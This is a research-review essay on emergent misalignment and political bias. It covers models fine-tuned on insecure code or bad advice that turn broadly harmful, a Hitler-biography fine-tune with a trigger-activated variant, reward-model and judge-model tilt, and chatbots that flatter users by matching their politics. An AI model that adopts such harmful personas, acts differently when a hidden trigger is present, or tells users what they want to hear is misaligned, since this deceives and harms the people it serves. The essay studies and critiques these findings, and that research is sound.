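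A questionnaire could also miss a real effect. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful responses covering three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. So a model trained on bad financial advice might give alarming advice about how to vote but answer a multiple-choice questionnaire much as before. Testing both kinds of response would be sensible.

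### Is there one harmful character?

If training on harmful data always produced the same harmful persona, researchers could measure that persona's political views. There is some evidence that different harmful datasets have a common effect. Soligo and colleagues compared the directions for misalignment in models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and advice about extreme sports, and found cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing the same direction from the different models also made them behave better. But a shared direction for harmful behaviour doesn't show that the models share a whole persona with political views.

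*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tests whether the models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 150 times whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 questions and counted how often at least one of the ten was harmful.

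| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Worst of ten answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The study calls the first group coherent personas and the others inverted personas. When the insecure-code model was asked to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97 per cent of the time if its answer was harmless but 14 per cent if it was harmful. A model's description of its own politics could be just as unreliable, so a test should look at what the model writes about particular policies.

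Some of these models don't even describe themselves consistently. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each. A judge model sorted the answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the fraction of answers in position *k*, the effective number of positions is

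*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

This measure equals 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Ordinary chat models averaged about 1.06, while GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities. An average political score for such a model might not describe any of those identities.

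Costa and Vicente's explanation is persona-model collapse, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to represent different characters and may also shift the Assistant toward a darker one. They measured Qwen3's activations as it prepared to play 1,000 different people, and found that the activations varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. They tested only one model, with one training run of each kind, but the result fits the all-or-nothing answers. GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table perfectly when instructed to, so the questionnaire results don't come from a failure to follow instructions.

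A model may give misaligned answers without having adopted a villainous persona. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on harmless aesthetic preferences and found that 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0 per cent for misaligned code. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues warn that such rates can't show whether the cause is a persona, weakened safety training or lost ability.

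The kind of harm varies too. The benchmark from Domingues and colleagues has 3,202 test items covering abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. For each behaviour, the score is the increase in its rate as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

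A rise from 10 to 28 per cent scores 0.2. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the standard questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

A political view could therefore appear after training on bad medical advice but not after training on insecure code. The benchmark has no category for partisan opinion, but researchers can add new behaviours to it. They could add one that records which side an answer takes without counting either side as misaligned.

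### The Hitler biography

A model can also adopt a villain's politics after training on harmless facts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on individually harmless answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. They reported that the model identified as Hitler and expressed extreme views.

In their coherence study, Graham and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and got less consistent results. When asked "Who are you?", the model often replied that it was the chancellor of Germany, but it was just as likely to answer Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" They conclude that the model doesn't have a coherent Hitler persona and seems to bring up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context. A version trained to do this only after a trigger showed the same confusion when the trigger was present. A general loss of ability probably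 doesn't explain either result, since the main model did as well at school mathematics as the original.

This difference matters for bundling because a model that has taken on a character should give that character's opinions even on subjects the training never mentioned, such as pensions, while one that is only preoccupied with Nazism might just repeat Nazi slogans. A more useful version of the experiment would train models on harmless facts about mainstream politicians from each side, then check whether models that adopt the politicians' views also become harmful.

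### Fiction or political writing?

If the harmful character comes from pretraining, it could come from novels and fan pages, which contain many villains, or from political writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and looked for features that had become more active. They then strengthened 126 promising features one at a time in models without the harmful training, and 25 of them produced coherent misaligned answers. The table shows a leading feature from each model, labeled by a language model.

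| Model | Feature | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

The gender feature responds to moralising about gender, sexuality and social roles, often in policy debates. The test had eight questions with 30 answers each, and one was about gender roles. Even if every answer to that question counted as misaligned, those answers would account for only 12.5 of the 35 percentage points, so most of the misaligned answers must have come from other questions.

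This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a link between a contested subject and harm inside a model. But it isn't evidence about a particular view, because the feature's description doesn't mention a side and the feature may track a commanding tone. The feature also doesn't seem to be the main cause of misalignment in Gemma 2. In the model trained on bad legal advice, weakening it reduced misaligned answers only from 16.7 to 14.6 per cent, while weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced them to 0.4 per cent.

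To trace where such features come from, the team measured how strongly a million web documents activated 23 of them. Some features responded most to dark fictional characters, and others to accounts of abuse and control. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on many subjects. The top documents were mostly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral topics, along with fan pages about fictional characters.

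So the harmful character probably isn't drawn from fiction alone. But the study doesn't report whether the political posts came from the left or the right, and mockery and urgent calls to action are common on both sides. Researchers could sort the top posts by political side and compare them with all the political posts in the collection. If one side were heavily over-represented, even among posts with a similar tone, bundling could plausibly begin this way in pretraining.

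There are two other reasons for caution. A document that activates a feature may not have helped create it, and the models' real training data is not public. Vetter and colleagues also chose the candidate features by hand, prioritizing jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm. They probably would not have chosen a feature for ordinary conservatism or socialism.

Training on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised the rate to as much as 10.4 per cent with little incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0 per cent in the same model with the same settings. One of the team's interpretations is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to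 the Assistant. If that is right, a hostile political blog in the pretraining data may matter less than a hostile answer in the Assistant's own voice.

Models don't seem to need stories about evil AI to become misaligned either. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models whose pretraining differed in what it taught them about how AIs behave. All four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI.

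### What a villain's opinions would show

If a political questionnaire showed that models trained on insecure code had come to favour much lower immigration, it would not follow that the models regard people who want lower immigration as villains. Hitler disliked smoking, so a model that took on his identity might speak out against cigarettes, but that would not show that it considers opponents of smoking to be Nazis.

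The first step would be to show that harmful training favours one side. Models trained on harmful answers would have to move further toward the view than models trained on good answers to the same questions, and this would have to hold across several unrelated kinds of harmful data. A model that became more extreme in both directions, as the one trained on false food-safety advice did, wouldn't count. A consistent shift toward the view would show bundling in one direction, from harm to the view.

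To show that the model treats people who hold a political view as likely villains, researchers would also have to train it on that view and find that it behaves more harmfully than after training on the opposing view. *On Emergent Misalignment* proposes the related experiment of training models on several extreme ideologies, some obviously evil and others "simply different", to see which cause misalignment.

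Even together, the two results wouldn't show that alignment training was responsible, since the link could come from the pretraining text. The same post proposes testing the two explanations by teaching a model throughout its later training that some arbitrary word, such as "shibboleth", is forbidden, then fine-tuning it on malicious code and seeing whether it starts using the word.

The political version of the experiment would train one copy of a model against supporting rent control and another against opposing it, then train both on insecure code. If each copy adopted the opinion it had been trained against, alignment training would have created the link. If both moved to the same side, the pretraining text would be the more likely source.

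## Do reward models and graders score political views as harm?

Reward models tend to score left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones, though the order reverses on taxation. This doesn't show that they treat right-leaning views as harmful, because a reward model's single score covers everything from accuracy to tone. Most of the misalignment rates in this field come from judge models, and some of their instructions list certain political opinions as a kind of misalignment.

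### How a tilt in the scores becomes a tilt in behaviour

The usual method for training a reward model on a rater's comparisons, which Elle (2025) describes in *Reward Model Perspectives*, assumes that the rater's choice depends on the rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the two answers:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities computed from them fit the raters' choices. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. If raters choose the left-leaning answer 62 per cent of the time, its reward ends up about 0.5 points higher.

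The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards without straying too far from the original model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose the original model gives left-leaning and right-leaning answers equally often, and the left-leaning ones earn rewards 0.5 points higher.

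| β | Left-leaning answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

A preference held by a modest majority of raters can therefore appear in nearly all of the model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for flattery, in which the reward model learns from raters who favour answers that agree with them, and training then amplifies that preference.

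A reward model biased against a political view makes that view rarer, but it doesn't necessarily bundle the view with harm. In the invented example about tax opinions, bundling happened only if training made benign holders of a view rarer by a larger factor than hostile ones. Suppose β is 1, a polite partisan answer scores one point below a neutral answer, and an abusive partisan answer scores three points below it. Relative to the neutral answer, training cuts the odds of the polite answer to 37 per cent of their original value and the odds of the abusive one to 5 per cent. Benign characters then make up a larger share of those who hold the view, so this reward model should make bundling less likely despite its bias against the view. A reward model that penalises polite partisanship more heavily than abuse is the worrying case.

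### Matched statements from the left and the right

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, were the first to measure political tilt in reward models on a large scale. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was larger in the larger models, although the models also differed in their training data.

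Human preferences mix accuracy with politeness and much else, so the team next trained reward models on truth alone. They used four datasets of true and false statements, covering scientific knowledge, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers, and obvious facts written by language models. They removed the little political content they found, which was about 2 per cent of one dataset and under 1 per cent of the others. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the left-leaning statements still scored higher. The gap again usually grew with model size.

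Word patterns could explain this bias if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. On the obvious facts, it had a similar bias to the full reward models, so word patterns may well explain the result there. They found no clear relationship on the other three datasets and did not determine the cause.

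The tilt also depends on the topic. The table combines the study's overall political effect with its effect for each topic. A positive number means the right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
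| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Training a chatbot with these reward models would push it slightly toward supporting tax cuts and more strongly toward supporting unions. That combination doesn't fit any single left-wing or right-wing character very well, so it is less likely that the reward models simply give lower scores to text that sounds conservative.

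There are other reasons not to read the scores as judgements of harm. A model trained only to tell true statements from false ones hasn't been trained to recognise harm, so it may give a statement a low score because the statement resembles a falsehood. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive statements for one side. And the team didn't score abusive versions of the same views, so the results can't show whether a polite conservative or socialist opinion loses as many points as an insult.

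### Whose opinions earn high scores?

Later work suggests "left-leaning" is too simple a description of reward models. Elle converted seven models' rewards for the possible answers to 493 survey questions into percentages, then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from groups with more extreme political ideologies. The ranking of groups by closeness was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, or 0.83 among political parties.

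Elle and Fulay and colleagues measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Elle's measure gives higher similarity scores to groups whose members disagree with each other, at least when a reward model spreads its scores evenly. Suppose a model splits 50–50 between two answers. A group that splits 55–45 gets a similarity of 0.95, while a group that splits 90–10 gets 0.60, whichever answer the majority prefers. People with strong ideologies tend to agree among themselves, which may account for part of their distance from the models.

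Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues show that it keeps some of that model's values in addition to those it learns from raters. They used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built from Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about personal achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". This difference appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, and the original language models differed in the same way.

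The Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Since conservatives tend to stress authority, loyalty and sanctity, neither family clearly favors one political side. One-word answers are also very different from policy arguments. But if political preferences carry over in the same way, a developer could use a politically balanced panel of raters and still end up with a politically biased reward model.

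### What judge models count as misaligned

In research on emergent misalignment, a judge model usually scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. Domingues and colleagues, like the original study, count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is coherent enough to grade. A cut-off like this can magnify a small bias. If a judge takes ten points off coherent traditionalist answers that would otherwise score 35, all of them count as misaligned.

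Misalignment rates can depend on the judge even without any political bias. *Position* reports an experiment in which the rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at the cut-off counted. It also points out that many studies use leading phrases in their instructions to the judge, such as "I am worried it might be harmful". A judge that reads this may be harsher on any answer that sounds controversial.

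Some instructions mention politics explicitly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how later training affects a model's character, the judge tags each answer with any of ten categories. One is political extremism, which covers fascism and calls for political violence. Another is "politically sensitive", which covers controversial views on gender, race, religion and similar subjects that are outside the mainstream but not extremist. An answer tagged only as politically sensitive counts as subtly misaligned.

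The instructions exempt mainstream views, which should protect most ordinary conservatives and progressives. But they don't define the mainstream, which leaves that to the judge model. For example, the view that mothers of young children should stay at home is common in some countries and unusual in others. Because of the examples in the instructions, an unusual opinion on gender clearly falls under the category, while an equally unusual opinion on taxes may not.

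One of the study's eight standard questions asks about gender roles, so counting politically sensitive answers as subtly misaligned could create an apparent link between traditional views and misalignment. The study asks each question 25 times, for a total of 200 answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to hold traditional views about the family and changes nothing else. If the judge tags 10 of the 25 answers on gender roles as politically sensitive, the model gets a subtle misalignment score of 5 per cent. That is close to the 5.9 per cent that another model scored after training on harmless aesthetic tastes. A reader who saw only the total might conclude that traditional views make a model dangerous. A model trained to say that the family is an oppressive institution could get the same score.

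The categories make this mistake easy to find, because a researcher can leave out the political tag and count again. A single alignment score doesn't show why it is low. Domingues and colleagues go further and have the judges look for one named behaviour at a time. For discrimination and deception, the judges compare the answer with a reference answer or a known fact, which leaves less room for their own ideas of what is acceptable.

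A rubric can also penalise balanced answers. When Graham and colleagues scored answers to their hard-right prompts, they told the judge to consider whether an answer legitimised a bigoted premise by presenting "both sides". That is reasonable for a question about whether the Holocaust happened. But many people would want a balanced answer if the premise is that immigration lowers wages, so the instruction works only if the judge can tell bigoted premises from contested ones.

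Judge models may score answers as slanted that people would consider balanced. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer. The left-leaning one scored 50 on average and the right-leaning one −62, but the balanced one scored 15.5 instead of zero. The test used only one balanced answer, which may really have leaned slightly left. If the judges were at fault, a model would have to lean slightly right to be scored as neutral.

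A grader's political outlook can also change what it counts as hateful. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models look for hate speech while playing people with different politics. Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts when it played left-leaning people, regardless of which political group the posts attacked. Two larger models were more likely to flag attacks on their assigned character's own side. Because the roles were assigned, the results don't show how the same models would grade by default.

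### Authoritarian or only traditional?

A researcher might hope to avoid these judgements by using an established psychological scale. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) combines 15 such questionnaires with more realistic tasks to test 17 models for authoritarianism. It uses the concept of right-wing authoritarianism, which has three parts. Authoritarian aggression is support for harming people when a proper authority approves, authoritarian submission is compliance with authority, and conventionalism is a strong commitment to traditional social norms.

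Einwiller and colleagues stress that the concept doesn't measure party-political conservatism, but in practice the two are hard to separate. Many religious people hold strongly to traditional norms without wanting to punish anyone who doesn't. An ordinary conservative voter might agree with the questionnaire item that the country needs law and order instead of more civil rights. Einwiller and colleagues also mention that training a model always to oppose the death penalty could lower its score on some items, so training it to take the other side of this contested issue would presumably raise its score. When John Duckitt and colleagues revised the concept in 2010, they called two of its three parts conservatism and traditionalism.

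For realistic requests, such as writing a policy statement, the benchmark counts an answer as authoritarian if it expresses any of the three parts without enough criticism. A speech praising traditional marriage could qualify. Training a model on traditional views of the family might therefore raise its authoritarianism score without making it any more willing to defend repression. The benchmark also scores the three parts separately, which would reveal this.

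The questionnaires also may not predict what a model does. All the models agreed with a substantial share of authoritarian statements, but only about 1 to 8 per cent of their answers to realistic requests counted as authoritarian. Across 14 models, multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.01 with scores on the realistic requests. The correlation rose to 0.65 when the models responded to the same statements in their own words, though with so few models both figures are very uncertain.

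Those written responses need judges, and the judges make mistakes. A panel of three models, checked against human labels, caught 38 per cent of the responses that agreed with an authoritarian statement and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the rest. The benchmark corrects for this with

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

If the panel flags 10 per cent of a model's responses, the corrected figure is 20 per cent, assuming the judges make errors at the same rate for every model. But a traditionalist model might never agree with the authoritarian statements and still write so warmly about order and duty that the panel wrongly flags 10 per cent of its responses. The correction would then turn a true rate of zero into 20 per cent. The human labels aren't neutral either, since the few annotators shared a cultural background, and Einwiller and colleagues say that people from elsewhere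 might judge differently.

### Do models refuse one side's supporters more often?

A model that learned in training to associate a political view with bad character might be less willing to help people who hold it. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an imaginary user. The table shows how often the model refused to make a political argument.

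| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning argument | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning argument | 68% | 40% |

The model seems to have told users what they wanted to hear. On average, it refused conservatives 56 per cent of the time and liberals 58 per cent. The user's politics also made no significant difference when the request was for dangerous or illegal information, such as how to cheat in an exam. These requests are a better test, because a model that treated a user's politics as a warning sign should be more careful in answering them.

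Users were treated differently even when they didn't mention politics. Fans of American football teams with more Republican supporters tended to receive refusals more like those given to conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). Los Angeles Chargers fans were refused more often for every type of request, for no obvious reason.

Studies of newer models give mixed results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that two Llama models refused to answer the same political questions more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative. In the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, race affected refusals more than ideology did. That model refused users described as Indigenous 43 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for every other group.

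Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which the user revealed a randomly assigned opinion before asking a question. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused to answer conservatives somewhat more often than liberals, Grok showed no difference, and Gemma refused everyone. Timoneda counts a balanced summary as a refusal if the system doesn't endorse it, so these figures don't measure willingness to help with a task.

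Models that do answer often adapt to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models shifted their answers about eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one. The models leaned left by default, so they had more room to move right, and those that leaned furthest left moved most. This looks like flattery and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models treat conservatives as villains.

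*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the user the same and varied the subject of the request. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms. A judge compared the tone and framing of the responses in many such pairs, and GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent for consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest of the seven commercial and open models compared, at 47 per cent.

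The study also reports a "helpfulness consistency" score, but this averages all the answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that was 70 per cent helpful to both sides would get the same score as one that was 100 per cent helpful to one side and 40 per cent to the other. The headline numbers show that current models treat matched subjects unevenly, but not which side they treat worse.

### When a low score is deserved

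Some political statements deserve low scores because they are false or demeaning. A grader isn't showing bias against the right when it marks down a defence of Nazism, or against the left when it marks down a denial of Stalin's famines. In Timoneda's experiment, five of the six systems gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism to every kind of user, as most people would want.

This could explain some of the tilt that Fulay and colleagues found. If many of the right-leaning statements on climate change denied well-established science, an accurate reward model ought to score them lower. However, the reward models trained on truth showed only a small gap on climate change and a larger one on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. Inaccuracy doesn't account for that pattern. (Whether honesty itself pulls a model to one side is a separate question.)

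Reward models also don't reliably give low scores to statements that demean people. Elle tested them on short stories, such as one in which a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing. The story doesn't identify who was responsible, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Some reward models gave their highest score to the stereotyped answer, and different models favoured different stereotypes. A low score for a conservative or socialist opinion is therefore weak evidence that the opinion is offensive, since the same reward model may give a high score to a plainly offensive statement.

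## Must an honest and harmless model lean to one side?

Most current chatbots lean somewhat to the left of the American centre, although the size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The evidence supports the claim that honesty will put a model at odds with one side or the other on particular facts, but this claim does not extend to disputes about values. It also does not go as far as the view of some people, who think that honesty and harmlessness make the left lean unavoidable. If they are right, a model that links certain right-leaning views with bad conduct may have learned something true.

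### How far current models lean

In June 2026, the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3. It was 50 per cent even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave arguments from both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

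The Post had told the models to use no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes repeating the test on two of the models while removing the restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
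| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30 per cent of Democrats backed its supposedly left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 per cent of Republicans backed its supposedly right-leaning one. For example, the Post had treated support for conquering new territory as the right-leaning position, though most Republicans don't hold it.

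An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When judge models rated the overall slant of the answers used for the last row, they placed 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, compared with 16 per cent of Claude's. Most of the slanted answers leaned only moderately. The true figures may be lower, because judge models sometimes score balanced text as left-leaning, but the gap between the two models is large.

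OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* is far more reassuring, estimating that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. But "all responses" includes recipes, code and everything else people ask for, so we can learn very little from this figure about how ChatGPT answers a question on immigration.

### Why forced choices and free answers disagree

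Suppose a model slightly favors the left-leaning option on each of 50 questions. If it has to pick one option each time, it will pick the left-leaning one all 50 times and look strongly partisan. If it can write at length, it will give the two sides nearly equal space and look balanced. Forced-choice tests can therefore make a small preference look large, and free answers can make it hard to detect even when it is consistent.

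This helps reconcile the left-leaning results of many questionnaires with the balanced text that Tam got from Llama. Tam's suggestion that the lean may be an artefact of the format can't be the whole explanation. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports a lean to the left on four measures, one of which compared the models' writing with the language of members of Congress. In *PoliticsBench*, seven of eight models leaned left while acting out political scenarios.

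A questionnaire also gives a model hints about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports that models asked to describe the person behind a standard test question named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic-leaning one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a self-declared progressive Democrat and 19 per cent for a conservative Republican. Models can be wrong about the reasons for their own answers, but part of the measured lean may well come from giving the answer they think the questioner wants.

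Scoring causes further problems. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass and found that only 18 of its 62 statements affect the economic score. Switching one of those answers from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. Eight such switches would move GPT-4.1 from the −8.4 that Graham and colleagues measured to slightly right of centre. A score near the centre is also hard to interpret, because answering at random produces one too.

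### Left of which centre?

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. It crossed 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, which produced 148,302 texts. The study compared the models' positions under neutral wording with the parties' positions, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives some of the average distances, with the parties ordered from left to right.

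| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Distance is also an imperfect measure of political agreement. Every party position was −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that always scored 0 would be closest to the party with the least emphatic answers, regardless of that party's politics.

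The neutral wording also seems to have influenced the answers. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, and few people would support both. The study's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive answer. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, similarly found that fill-in-the-blank prompts overstated two other models' lean toward whatever claim the researcher had inserted, compared with more natural prompts.

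Comparisons between the Swedish models are more reliable, because they all received the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act, both conservative positions. It also stood out on migration and crime.

Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Part of the contrast may be because the Swedish centre is further left than the American one, so the same text counts as left-leaning in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

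Even within one country, the result can change with the kind of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, eight leading models agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, their agreement with Die Mitte was 22 percentage points higher than with the Social Democrats. The referendums allowed only yes or no, so forcing a choice doesn't always produce a lean to the left. But GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision on 47 of the 48 referendums and may have memorized some of the results.

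An overall score can also hide opposite leanings. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others.

### Hagendorff's argument

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) accepts that models lean left and argues that they should.

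1. Alignment aims to make models helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Harmlessness, as developers understand it, means avoiding harm, treating people fairly and including everyone. Progressives stress these values. Developers' guidelines leave out others that conservatives also stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
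4. A model trained to be harmless and honest must therefore lean left.
5. Researchers who treat the lean as a fault to correct are in effect arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff supports the link between left-wing politics and good conduct with research that compares group averages. Some studies find that left-leaning people score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that manipulative tendencies are more common on the right. Others associate left-leaning governments with less inequality, lower military spending and, in the United States, longer lives.

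Averages like these are weak evidence about any particular person. If right-leaning people scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on a test of manipulativeness (an invented figure), a randomly chosen right-leaning person would outscore a randomly chosen left-leaning one only 56 per cent of the time. They are even weaker evidence about a view, because a manipulative person can hold a sensible opinion about capital gains tax.

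For some of the outcomes, Hagendorff also assumes what he needs to prove. One of the main disagreements between the left and the right is whether lower inequality is worth its downsides. Lower military spending prevents harm only if it doesn't encourage an attack.

### Harmless conduct and harmless policies

The second premise describes current models fairly well. In *PoliticsBench*, models averaged 17 out of 20 for egalitarianism but 7 for respect for tradition and 6 for deference to authority.

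When developers train a model to be harmless, they are mainly concerned with its own conduct, such as whether it helps someone build a bomb or bully a classmate. This doesn't commit the model to any view about which laws cause the least harm. For example, a model that refuses to write threats needn't oppose a larger army.

A concern for harm doesn't favour one side in policy debates either. People who oppose abortion believe it kills someone, while their opponents point to the harm of forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy. Longer sentences harm prisoners but may protect the public. Someone worried about harm might also want to restrict gambling or drugs, or might be wary of rapid social change. In each case, people disagree about whose interests count, how much they count, and what effects a policy will have.

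Hagendorff acknowledges that right-wing alignment could emphasise community, authority and sacredness, which means the lean comes partly from which values developers choose. Leaving out an instruction to honour tradition also isn't the same as telling a model to reject tradition.

The best reply on Hagendorff's behalf is that developers have to decide what counts as harm, and any decision will suit some people better than others. That is a good reason to expect some lean, but it doesn't show that the lean must be to the left or extend to taxes. In the surveys of 99 countries, people with conservative views on culture often favoured redistribution, so even firmly progressive views on gender would give a model no logical reason to adopt progressive economics.

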